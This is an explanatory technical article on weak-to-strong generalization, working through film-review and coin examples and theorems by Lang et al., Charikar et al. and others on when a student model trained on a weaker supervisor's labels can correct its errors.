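# Pseudolabel correction, coverage expansion and the limits of learning from a weaker supervisor

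## Training a student on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model trained only on labels from a less accurate model becomes more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves at OpenAI, and they used small models as stand-ins for the people. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) traces the observation back at least to a 2006 paper on model compression. The effect is also useful in practice because correct labels are expensive, and many practitioners instead use simple rules or the output of a cheap language model.

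It is puzzling that a student can outperform its supervisor, because training pushes the student towards the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. A student that matched its supervisor everywhere would make the same mistakes, so it can only do better by disagreeing with the supervisor on some inputs.

### A rule for film reviews

Suppose someone wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative and has plenty of reviews but no labels. They write a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. Then they train a language model on the reviews the rule labelled. Lang and colleagues use this example throughout their paper. Their version of the rule labels only about 6% of a standard collection of IMDb reviews, and some of those labels are wrong. For example, it labels one negative review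 positive because the review calls watching the film "an incredible burden".

The rule is the *supervisor*, and the language model is the *student*. A label from the supervisor is a *pseudolabel*. Reviews that contain one of the two words are *covered* inputs, and the rest, on which the supervisor abstains, are *uncovered*. A supervisor can also be a small neural network or a person. Many supervisors never abstain, so every input is covered.

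The student's *true error* is the share of reviews it gets wrong. Its *disagreement* is the share of covered reviews on which its answer differs from the pseudolabel. The goal is a low true error, but we can measure only the disagreement during training.

A student can do worse by the standard of its training, which is agreement with the rule, and still have a lower true error. Suppose the rule covers 60 of 1,000 reviews and gets 12 of those 60 wrong, an error of 20% on covered inputs. A student that copies the rule has zero disagreement and the same 20% error. Another student corrects 8 of the 12 wrong labels but also changes 2 of the 48 correct labels to wrong ones. It disagrees with the rule on 10 of the 60 reviews, about 17%, but is wrong on only 6, or 10%.

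Lang and colleagues call this improvement on covered inputs *pseudolabel correction*. The other effect to explain is *coverage expansion*, in which the student does well on inputs it received no labels for. Random guessing would get about 470 of the 940 uncovered reviews wrong. If the student gets 188 wrong, it has learnt something about reviews that contain neither word, even though its labels came from a rule that uses only those two words.

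Training on a weaker model's labels does not guarantee pseudolabel correction or coverage expansion. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that represents a review only as a bag of words, with one adjustable weight per word, can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. That student fits the pseudolabels perfectly but cannot classify any uncovered review. They contrast it with a student that has the same supervisor and reviews but is a linear classifier built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. This student improves on the rule overall, though in their measurements only one of the two classes showed a clear correction of covered labels.

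### Fixed errors and random noise

The rule's mistakes could be treated as label noise, which has a large literature, but "noise" covers two kinds of error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random error, which varies unpredictably from one item to the next, from systematic error, which departs from the right answer in a consistent way. A language model that labels texts can make random errors because its output is randomly sampled, and systematic errors because it regularly misreads certain topics or styles.

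Random error is the easier problem because it averages out. If a labeller knows the right answer but flips each label independently with probability 20%, the majority label across 25 paraphrases of the same review will be wrong about 4 times in 10,000. The rule, by contrast, mislabels all 25 paraphrases if they all keep the phrase "incredible burden", and it would mislabel 25,000 of them too. Its errors are a fixed function of the text, so they recur wherever the same feature does, and more data of the same kind only reinforces them.

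The difference also shows up in what training rewards. With two classes and independent flips at rate ε, a classifier's expected disagreement with fresh noisy labels is

disagreement = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true error.

As long as ε is below one half, lower disagreement with the labels means lower true error, and the perfect classifier has the lowest disagreement possible. At ε = 0.2, it disagrees with 20% of the labels, while a classifier with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. This relationship can fail when the errors are fixed. If the rule is wrong on 20% of covered reviews, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a perfect copy of the rule disagrees with none. Training that minimized disagreement over all possible classifiers, with unlimited data, would therefore choose the copy. Lang and colleagues decline to use the standard noise models for this reason, since the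 wrong labels depend on the input and not on chance.

Experiments suggest that random label errors harm a student less than systematic ones. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022), Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier language model, on English news articles in four categories after randomly changing 70% of the labels to wrong ones. Accuracy on clean test data fell by only about 10%. The errors were spread evenly, so among the articles in each category the right label was still the most common, at 30% against about 23% for each wrong one. On Hausa news labelled using lists of place names and similar rules, half the labels were wrong and accuracy fell by up to 35%. The Hausa collection had only about 2,000 training texts against 108,000 for the English one, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference.

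Burns and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, in which they held the accuracy of the labels constant. They took a fixed numerical representation of science questions and built supervisors that could use only some of its features. Their students could use all of the features, so they could reproduce any supervisor exactly. These students became only a little more accurate than their supervisors. When the labels were instead correct ones flipped at random until they were equally inaccurate, the students became much more accurate than the labels. In a more extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into the question itself, and the students' average gain nearly disappeared. What a student learns therefore depends on how easily it can reproduce the supervisor's errors, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

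### The 2023 experiments

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used language models from the GPT-4 family that differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. To set a ceiling, they separately trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure, the *performance gap recovered*, is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over the supervisor. In a side experiment on images, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or about 42%. On 22 language datasets, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when an extra training term rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions. On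 chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, the task of predicting which of several chatbot answers a person will prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

Students also showed signs of copying. They often agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can only happen if they repeat some of the mistakes. Where the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. Yet larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Later engineering work has improved the results without settling why. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a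 week tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences with two small models and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap, while a team of automated research agents found a method that recovered 0.97. When they applied one of the agents' better ideas to a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise.

### Error, capacity and stopping

The share of wrong answers, the measure used so far, is called the *classification error*. When the answer is a number, such as a star rating, most papers instead use the *squared error*, which is the squared difference between prediction and truth, averaged over inputs. For a three-star review, the squared difference is 1 if the model predicts four stars and 4 if it predicts five.

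A *hypothesis class* is the set of all functions that a model could become through training. For the bag-of-words student it is every weighting of individual words, and the rule for film reviews, restricted to the texts it covers, is in that set. What lies outside the class can matter as much as what lies inside. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Let *u*, *z* and *v* be three independent fair coins, each worth +1 or −1, and let the supervisor's label be 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student's class contains only combinations of *u* and *z*, so the closest it can come to the labels is 2*u* + *z*. Squared errors of independent coins add up, which makes the comparison easy:

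| If the truth is | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −½*u* − *v* | 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 1 = 8.25 |
| ½*u* + *v* | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 | 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25 |

The student drops the *v* part of the label in both rows. This helps in the upper row, where that part was wrong, and hurts in the lower row, where it was right. The two rows look identical to an observer without the correct answers, so no amount of unlabelled data can show whether this student has outperformed its supervisor.

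Modern networks are usually far less restricted. A model is *overparameterized* if it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. Such a model can usually fit every training label exactly, which is called *interpolation*, and many parameter settings will do so. With a single training example whose two features are 2 and 1 and whose label is 5, the weights (2, 1) fit exactly, and so do (2.5, 0) and (0, 5). Theorists often study the *minimum-norm* solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, here (2, 1), because common training procedures for linear models reach it when the weights start at zero. A student that interpolates its supervisor's labels copies the supervisor only on the training examples. It may differ on every other input, and those differences can help or hurt. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, for one kind of small image network, a student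 that fits a weak model's labels can either come close to the best possible accuracy (*benign overfitting*) or get worse (*harmful overfitting*).

*Early stopping* means ending training before the student fully fits the labels. Zhu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on clean data peaked and then dropped as it memorized the wrong labels, so the aim is to stop near the peak. Without correct labels, the usual method is to hold out some pseudolabelled examples and stop once the student no longer improves on them. This works tolerably for random label flips, but when the errors are fixed, the held-out examples contain the same mistakes. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap when they chose the stopping point using correct labels, which a real user would not have.

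### Theory since 2024

Earlier theory of learning from rules could not explain pseudolabel correction or coverage expansion. Lang and colleagues apply a 2020 error bound by Fu and colleagues to the film-review example. The bound is 4α(1 − α) on covered inputs, where α is the supervisor's error on those inputs, and 100% on uncovered inputs. With α = 0.2 and 6% coverage, the overall bound is about 98%, whereas random guessing would give an error of 50%. Another standard analysis assumed that the text carries no further information about the right answer once the pseudolabel is known, which would make training a student pointless.

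The explanations published from 2024 onwards differ on what stops the student from copying its supervisor. For Lang and colleagues, it depends on whether wrongly labelled inputs in the data have correctly labelled ones nearby. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that other theorists have given the student: more capacity than the supervisor, stronger or different regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights small, for example), and early stopping. It removes all three by giving the student the same class of functions and the same training rule as its supervisor. The minimum-norm student still cannot reproduce the supervisor exactly, because the number of pseudolabels is limited. Each of these results depends on its own assumptions, some of which are much more plausible for real models than others. Each explanation needs to establish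 what in the data, the student or the training prevents copying, and whether the part the student fails to copy is the part that was wrong.

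## Why the student must disagree with its supervisor to beat it

### What a given amount of disagreement can gain

Take a classification task in which the supervisor labels every input. Let *a* be the supervisor's error, *d* the student's disagreement with the supervisor, and *e* the student's true error, each as a share of all inputs. Wherever the student is wrong, either the supervisor is wrong too or the two disagree, so *e* is at most *a* + *d*. Wherever the supervisor is wrong, either the student is wrong too or the two disagree, so *a* is at most *e* + *d*. Together these give

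a − d ≤ e ≤ a + d.

Mathematicians call these triangle inequalities because the same relation holds between the side lengths of a triangle. Lang and colleagues call the upper one the trivial bound and use it as the baseline for their theorem.

Suppose *a* = 0.20 and *d* = 0.05. Out of 1,000 reviews, the supervisor gets 200 wrong and the student changes 50 of the labels. If all 50 changes correct wrong labels, the student makes 150 errors, and if all 50 replace correct labels with wrong ones, it makes 250. The student's error is therefore between 0.15 and 0.25, so it can beat the supervisor by at most 0.05, however capable it is. To make half as many errors as the supervisor, it would have to disagree on at least 10% of the reviews.

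With two classes we can be exact, because changing a wrong label always makes it right. If a share *p* of the student's disagreements fall on the supervisor's errors, then

e = a + d(1 − 2p).

The student beats its supervisor only if *p* is above one half. In the earlier example of 60 covered reviews, the student changed 10 of the supervisor's labels, 8 of which were wrong, so *p* was 0.8 and the error fell from 20% to 10%. With more than two classes the requirement is a little stricter, since the student can replace one wrong label with another.

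### Why the labels alone cannot guarantee a gain

Suppose a training procedure sees only the inputs and the pseudolabels, and produces a student that disagrees with 5% of the labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong and every disagreement corrects one of them, the student's error is 15%. But the same labels could all have been correct. The procedure would then receive the same data and produce the same student, but every disagreement would be a mistake, so the student's error would be 5% and the supervisor's zero. A student is guaranteed never to do worse than its supervisor only if it copies the supervisor's labels, in which case it never does better either. Pretraining doesn't remove this problem, because the pretrained student is also the same in both cases, although what it has already learnt may be a good reason to think one case more likely.

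One could object that nobody expects a perfect supervisor. A user might have checked a few hundred labels and found that about 20% are wrong. But knowing how many labels are wrong does not tell the student which ones. Suppose that, given the labels, the errors fall on a uniformly random fraction *a* of the inputs. Then whichever labels the student changes, a share *a* of them will be wrong on average, so *p* = *a* and the student's expected error is

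a + d(1 − 2a).

With *a* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, this is 0.26. Out of 1,000 labels, the student changes 100, correcting about 20 and spoiling about 80, so errors rise from 200 to 260. When *a* is under one half, the expected error is never below *a*.

This can be reconciled with the evidence that random label errors are the easier kind to learn from. Averaging over paraphrases works only because they share a right answer, so a label that differs from the rest is probably a mistake. In the calculation above, the student can't use surrounding labels to spot errors, because an error is equally likely on every input regardless of those labels.

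Every proof that a student beats its supervisor must therefore assume enough about where the supervisor's errors lie to show that more than half of the student's disagreements with it fall on those errors. Lang and colleagues, for example, assume an expansion condition, under which wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours.

### A student that copies

The bag-of-words student from the opening section gives "incredible" a weight of 1, "horrible" a weight of −1 and every other word a weight of 0. It therefore agrees with the rule on every covered review, so *d* = 0 and the triangle inequalities give *e* = *a*.

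Longer training would not help, since this student already has the lowest disagreement possible. Changing the training objective might help, for example by adding a penalty on the squared weights, which Lang and colleagues mention. If "wonderful" appeared in every covered review that contained "incredible", a weight of ½ on each word would give those reviews the same score as before but reduce the sum of squares from 1 to ½. The student could then classify uncovered reviews that contain "wonderful". Whether it would also correct any of the rule's errors depends on which other words receive weight.

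### When disagreement guarantees a gain

For numerical predictions, there is a case in which the student's gain is at least as large as its disagreement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a student that keeps its pretrained network fixed and trains only a final layer on top. They measure everything in squared error, including the disagreement, which they call the *misfit*. Their theorem has three assumptions:

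- The student's hypothesis class is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. Linear final layers satisfy this.
- The truth is in the class. This is known as *realizability*.
- The student is the function in the class that disagrees least with the supervisor, measured over all inputs and not just a sample.

They assume nothing about the supervisor. The conclusion is that

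student's squared error ≤ supervisor's squared error − disagreement.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Write *t* for the truth, *w* for the supervisor's prediction and *s* for the student's, and let "avg" stand for the average over inputs. Since *t* − *w* is the sum of *t* − *s* and *s* − *w*,

avg (t − w)² = avg (t − s)² + avg (s − w)² + 2 avg (t − s)(s − w).

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the first two terms on the right are the student's error and the disagreement. The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. To see that it isn't, move the student a small fraction *h* of the way towards the truth, to *s* + *h*(*t* − *s*). Convexity guarantees that this function is still in the class. Its disagreement with the supervisor is

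avg (s − w)² + 2h avg (t − s)(s − w) + h² avg (t − s)².

The student was already the best fit, so this cannot be less than avg (s − w)². Subtracting that term and dividing by *h* leaves

2 avg (t − s)(s − w) + h avg (t − s)² ≥ 0.

This holds for every *h* between 0 and 1, however small, so the first term cannot be negative.

If the supervisor's squared error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.09, the theorem says the student's squared error is at most 0.16. The triangle inequality applies to the square roots, 0.5 and 0.3, so it puts the student's root error between 0.2 and 0.8 and its squared error between 0.04 and 0.64. The theorem lowers the upper bound to 0.16 and leaves the lower bound at 0.04. If the class is linear, the student's squared error is exactly 0.16, because the student can also move directly away from the truth without leaving the class, which forces the last term in the proof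 to be zero.

So in classification the gain is at most the disagreement, while under these assumptions it is at least the disagreement. The theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility arguments, because realizability is an assumption about where the errors lie. If the student can represent the truth, any part of the labels it cannot fit must be error. In Li and Cai's coin example, the labels were 2*u* + *z* + *v* and the student could use only *u* and *z*. Suppose the truth is ½*u*, which the student can represent. The supervisor's error is 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25, and the student's is 3.25 because it drops *v*. The gain of 1 exactly equals the disagreement. But the student keeps the supervisor's mistakes about *u* and *z*, since it can represent those too.

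The guaranteed gain can also be zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) point out in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* that if the student's class contains the supervisor, the best fit is a copy of the supervisor. The theorem is therefore useful only when the student can represent the truth but not the supervisor. This is an odd thing to expect of the supposedly more capable model, but it makes more sense if "stronger" means having better features to build on rather than being able to fit everything.

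### When the assumptions fail

Without convexity, the student may be unable to move towards the truth in small steps. Suppose there is one input, the truth is 0.5, the supervisor predicts 0, and the student can only predict −0.3 or 0.5. Training selects −0.3 because it is closer to the supervisor's prediction. The supervisor's squared error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.09, as before, but the student's error is now 0.64, the largest the triangle inequality allows, even though the student could have predicted the truth exactly. Training all the layers of a neural network gives a non-convex class, so the theorem does not cover students fine-tuned in the usual way. Charikar and colleagues also tested three non-convex classes on synthetic data, by adding a nonlinear function after the final layer, and the gain still followed the disagreement closely.

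If the truth lies outside the class, part of what the student drops may have been correct. For a linear student we can work out the effect exactly. Let *r* be the part of the truth that no function in the class can represent. Then

gain = disagreement − 2 avg (w − s)r.

In the two coin examples from the opening section, the disagreement was 1. The formula gives a gain of 3 when *r* is −*v* and −1 when *r* is *v*, which matches the errors calculated there. If *r* is small, the damage is limited. With a disagreement of 0.09 and an average *r*² of 0.01, the gain is at least 0.09 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

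Charikar and colleagues prove a version that holds for any convex class and a finite number of pseudolabels. It adds one error term that grows with the square root of the average *r*², and others that shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. These terms can easily exceed the gain. In the example with errors of 0.25 and 0.09 and an average *r*² of 0.01, their inequalities guarantee only that the student's error is below about 0.38 even with unlimited labels, and this bound is higher than the supervisor's error.

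Their experiments gave similar results. The student was MolBERT, a language model pretrained on chemical structures, and the supervisors were much smaller models. All of them predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility. Plots of gain against disagreement followed the predicted line fairly well, but the bound itself did not hold. On one dataset, the best supervisor's error minus the disagreement was 0.90, but the student's error was 1.07. On another, the same subtraction gave −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error. The difference was still useful for ranking supervisors, since the supervisor with the smallest difference produced the best student on two of the three datasets. This method requires some correct labels to measure each supervisor's true error.

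Charikar and colleagues also swapped the two models, so that the one with the better features became the supervisor. The disagreement then matched the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain. The same happened when they kept the larger network as the student but gave both networks far less data to learn features from, which left the larger network with the worse features. We therefore can't tell much from the size of a disagreement until we know which model has the better features.

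### Extending the theorem to probabilities

Classifiers usually output probabilities, and training usually minimizes cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the theorem to this case by using *Bregman divergences*. To construct one, take a curve that bends upwards, draw its tangent at *y*, and measure how far the curve lies above the tangent at *x*. The curve *x*² gives the squared difference (*x* − *y*)². Another curve gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It depends on the order of the two, so KL(student, supervisor) and KL(supervisor, student) are generally different. The Pythagorean inequality holds for all Bregman divergences, and for a convex class that contains the truth it gives

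student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − KL(student, supervisor).

This result requires the student to minimize KL(student, supervisor), whereas ordinary training on the supervisor's probabilities minimizes KL(supervisor, student). It also concerns cross-entropy rather than the share of wrong answers. If the true probability of "positive" is 0.9, a supervisor that predicts 0.6 has a cross-entropy of about 0.55 and a student that predicts 0.8 has about 0.36, but both answer "positive".

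Convexity is a bigger obstacle in classification than in regression. The usual final layer turns a weighted sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve, and the average of two such curves can have two steps, which a single curve cannot. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted mixture of *k* final layers, which adds an error term proportional to √(*c*/*k*) for *c* classes. They used *k* = 100 in most of their experiments, which is plenty for two classes. But on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the gap between disagreement and gain did not shrink consistently as *k* grew.

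In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's tests on four language datasets, with GPT-2 models of different sizes, every student had a lower cross-entropy than its supervisor. But the disagreement was consistently larger than the gain, which the theorem allows only up to an error term. They attribute this largely to a failure of realizability, because their students still had a substantial loss when trained on correct labels. When they measured all errors against the best student trained on correct labels instead of against the truth, the gain matched the disagreement much better. This supports their explanation, but it also means that the theorem is better at predicting a student's progress towards that best student than towards the right answers.

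Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, do not assume convexity or realizability. They treat the supervisor as one of many that the same training process might have produced, and average over all of them. The expected gain is at least the expected disagreement minus a remainder, for which they give a formula. The remainder is zero if the student predicts the average of all the supervisors that could have led to it. Suppose the possible supervisors' predictions have a variance of 0.09 around an average that is 0.4 away from the truth. Their expected squared error is 0.4² + 0.09 = 0.25. A student that predicts the average has an error of 0.16, so its expected gain is 0.09, which equals its expected disagreement with the supervisor.

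The student still gains only by removing errors that vary from one supervisor to another, so errors that all the supervisors share remain. Xu and colleagues prove that these remaining errors vanish for one kind of very large linear student. Its gain is proportional to 1 − *g* when *g*, the number of pseudolabels divided by the number of input features, is below 1, so more labels mean less gain. But this is an extreme case, because whatever the supervisors have in common contributes almost nothing to their predictions. In experiments with GPT-2 and Qwen models, combining the predictions of several supervisors lowered the students' loss, but most of the remaining loss was the part that stays the same from one training run to the next, which averaging cannot remove.

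### Limits on the gain and the risk of training too long

Training on weak labels reduces disagreement, and with it the largest possible gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of the triangle inequalities for classifiers that output probabilities. They measure both error and disagreement by KL divergence, and show that

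supervisor's error − C√d ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√d,

where *d* is KL(supervisor, student). The lower bound holds for any student and any training method, and needs neither convexity nor realizability. However, the constant *C* depends on the smallest probability that any of the models assigns to a class, and it can be enormous. If that probability is 0.01, their formula makes *C* about 650. A disagreement of 0.01 would then allow the error to change by 65, when no error in this setting can exceed about 4.6. The bound is informative only when the disagreement is close to zero, where it forces the student's error to approach the supervisor's. Stricter limits need more specific assumptions, as with the floor at roughly the square of the supervisor's error that holds for some two-layer networks.

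Yao and colleagues prove a more practical bound for *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Their calibration error adds up the mismatch over all classes and ranges from 0 to 2. They show that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most 2√(1 − e^(−*d*)), which is about 0.20 for *d* = 0.01. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will therefore be badly calibrated too.

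Changing the loss function does not remove the limit on accuracy. In *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that the same square-root relationship holds for a wide family of measures of the difference between probability distributions, including KL divergence in either direction. A student that fits unlimited weak labels perfectly performs exactly like its supervisor, which they see as a justification for early stopping. The loss can still affect how well the student performs before it reaches that point, and in their experiments two losses that include KL(student, supervisor) consistently did better than ordinary cross-entropy.

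Yao, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of longer training on the task of picking the more harmless of two chatbot replies. They trained the supervisors on about 4,000 correctly labelled examples, then trained the students on another 4,000 that the supervisors had labelled. As the students trained for more epochs, they disagreed less with their supervisors and became less accurate. The students' calibration improved, because they were approaching supervisors that were better calibrated. The largest student, GPT-2-XL, eventually fell below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model. A perfect copy would also have scored 90.95%, so GPT-2-XL must still have disagreed with its supervisor on some test examples, and more often where the supervisor was right than where it was wrong.

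## Correcting wrong labels through correctly labelled neighbours

Lang and colleagues prove that a student can correct its supervisor if the wrong pseudolabels lie among correct ones and the student gives similar inputs the same label. If such a student copies a wrong label, it also mislabels some of the correctly labelled inputs around it, which raises its disagreement with the supervisor.

### Ten reviews

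Suppose ten covered film reviews are all truly negative, and the keyword rule labels eight of them negative and two positive. Two reviews are neighbours, joined by a line, if one is a paraphrase of the other. For instance, replacing "an incredible burden" with "a horrible burden" turns a review that the rule mislabels into a neighbour that it labels correctly. Suppose also that the student is fully robust, so it gives neighbours the same label.

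In a *mixed* graph, each of the two wrongly labelled reviews is a neighbour of four correctly labelled ones. This makes two separate groups of five, and the student must give all the reviews in a group the same label. It has three kinds of option:

| Groups that the student labels negative | Disagreements with the rule | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0 |
| One | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 8 | 10 |

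Training favours the student with the fewest disagreements, which here makes no errors. Copying one wrong label would remove one disagreement and add four.

In a *clustered* graph, the two wrongly labelled reviews are neighbours only of each other, and the eight correctly labelled ones are neighbours only of each other. A fully robust student can label the pair positive and the other eight negative, which matches the rule on every review and gives the student the same 20% error. The rule's accuracy and the student's robustness are the same as before, but the student can now copy the rule's errors without becoming less robust.

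### Neighbourhood, robustness and expansion

A *neighbourhood function* assigns each input x a set N(x) of neighbouring inputs. Lang and colleagues require only that it be symmetric, meaning that if x is in N(x′), then x′ is in N(x). For reviews, N(x) could be all the fluent paraphrases of x, or all the inputs whose numerical representation lies within a fixed distance of that of x. The neighbourhood N(U) of a set U contains every input that is a neighbour of at least one member of U.

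A student is *η-robust* at x if the probability that it labels a random neighbour of x differently from x is at most η. With η = 0, the student must give every neighbour the same label as x. Researchers call this adversarial robustness, because even an opponent who picked the worst neighbour could not change the student's label.

*Expansion* is a relation between two sets of inputs, A and B. Write P(U | B) for the share of B that belongs to U. The pair (A, B) satisfies *(c, q)-expansion* if, for every subset U of B,

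P(U | B) > q implies P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B).

If a subset of B makes up more than a fraction q of B, its neighbours must make up more than c times that fraction of A. For pseudolabel correction, B is the set of correctly labelled inputs with a particular true answer, and A is the set of wrongly labelled inputs with the same true answer. In the mixed graph, the four correctly labelled reviews in one group are half of B, and their one wrongly labelled neighbour is half of A, a ratio of 1. No other subset of B has a lower ratio, so the graph satisfies expansion for every c below 1, with q = 0. In the clustered graph, the ratio is zero for every subset. c can be at most 1, because the neighbours of all of B can make up at most all of A.

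Requiring every subset of B to expand would be unrealistic. Suppose half of the correctly labelled reviews have no wrongly labelled neighbours. This half of B reaches none of A, so the condition fails for every positive c unless q is at least one half. But the proof applies expansion to only one set for each student in the hypothesis class, the set of correctly labelled inputs that the student gets right and at which it is robust, so only these sets need to expand. If every student that gets the isolated reviews right also gets half of the others right, each such student's set is three-quarters of B. If that set reaches half of A, the ratio of the two fractions is about 0.67, even though the isolated reviews alone have a ratio of zero.

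With this restriction, the assumption depends partly on the student. A linear classifier on top of a fixed representation can produce relatively few such sets, while a student that can fit any labelling of the inputs can produce any subset. The restriction also makes it possible to estimate c from a finite sample, as Lang and colleagues do for film reviews.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem considers one true class at a time, for example the covered reviews that are truly negative. Within that class, let *a* be the share of inputs with a wrong pseudolabel, *d* the student's disagreement with the pseudolabels, *e* its true error, and *n* the share of inputs at which it is not fully robust. Theorem 4.1 of Lang and colleagues has these conditions:

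- The right answer and the pseudolabel are both fixed functions of the input, and *a* is above 0 and below one half.
- For the students in the hypothesis class, the sets of correctly labelled inputs that they get right and at which they are robust satisfy (c, q)-expansion to the wrongly labelled inputs, with q < ¾(1 − 2a).
- The student belongs to the class, and the share of inputs at which it disagrees with the pseudolabel or is not robust is at most (1 − a + 3ca)/4.

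The conclusion is that

e ≤ d + a(1 − 3c/2) + n × 2a/(1 − 2a).

With c = 0 and a fully robust student, this bound is the triangle inequality *e* ≤ *a* + *d* from the previous section. Expansion reduces the *a* in that inequality, and when c is above ⅔, the bound's second term is negative.

The third condition rules out students that are robust but wrong. A student that labels every review positive is perfectly robust, because it gives all neighbours the same label. But on the truly negative reviews, it disagrees with every correct pseudolabel. With a = 0.2 and c = 0.9, it disagrees with 80% of the pseudolabels on those reviews, and the condition allows at most 33.5%.

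The theorem also requires *a* to be below one half, because if the rule mislabelled most of the reviews in a well-mixed group, a robust student would minimize its disagreement with the rule by mislabelling all of them. The theorem treats each true class separately, so an overall error of 20% is not enough if the errors are concentrated in one class. If a rule is right on 95% of positive reviews but only 45% of negative ones, the theorem does not apply to the negative ones.

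### How the proof works

The argument is simplest for a fully robust student (*n* = 0). Let *g* be the share of correctly labelled inputs that the student gets right, and *b* the share of wrongly labelled inputs that it gets right.

1. Take the correctly labelled inputs that the student gets right. By expansion, their neighbours include more than a share *cg* of the wrongly labelled inputs.
2. The student gives these neighbours the same label, because it is robust. They also have the same right answer, because all the inputs are in one true class. The student is therefore right on them too, so *b* ≥ *cg*.
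3. The student disagrees with the supervisor wherever it gets a correctly labelled input wrong or a wrongly labelled input right. So *d* ≥ (1 − a)(1 − g) + ab.
4. The student's true error is *e* = (1 − a)(1 − g) + a(1 − b). Combining this with step 3 gives *e* ≤ *d* + *a* − 2ab.
5. The third condition of the theorem ensures that *g* is at least ¾. If it were lower, steps 2 and 3 would put the disagreement above the permitted limit. So *b* is at least ¾c, and *e* ≤ *d* + *a* − (3/2)ca.

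The bound on *q* guarantees that the set in step 1 is large enough for expansion to apply. For students that are not fully robust, Lang and colleagues account for the points where robustness fails, which produces the term in *n*.

The theorem improves on the triangle inequality by subtracting 2*ab* in step 4. When the student corrects a wrong label, *a* + *d* counts that input twice, once as a supervisor error and once as a disagreement. The student is right on that input, so both counts should be subtracted. Expansion guarantees many such inputs.

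Suppose the rule covers 1,000 negative reviews, labels 800 of them correctly and 200 wrongly, and c = 0.9. If a fully robust student gets all 800 right, it must also get at least 180 of the other 200 right, so it makes at most 20 errors, compared with the rule's 200.

### What the bound can certify

Now let the student be slightly less than fully robust, with *n* = 0.02, and suppose it disagrees with 19% of the pseudolabels. With a = 0.2 and c = 0.9 as before, the theorem gives

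e ≤ 0.19 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) + 0.02 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.133.

The triangle inequality allows this student an error of up to 0.39, so it cannot show that the student is better than its supervisor. Theorem 4.1 guarantees that the student makes at least a third fewer errors than the supervisor.

No student can meet the assumptions with a disagreement of *d* = 0.15, although the same formula would then give a better bound of about 0.093. A fully robust student that gets every correctly labelled input right must also correct at least 90% of the wrong labels, so it must disagree with at least 18% of all labels. Getting some correctly labelled inputs wrong only increases the disagreement. Allowing for 2% of inputs at which the student is not robust lowers the minimum to about 17.6%. If a trained student had a measured disagreement of 15%, then either c would be lower than assumed or the student would be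 less robust, and the bound of 0.093 would be unjustified.

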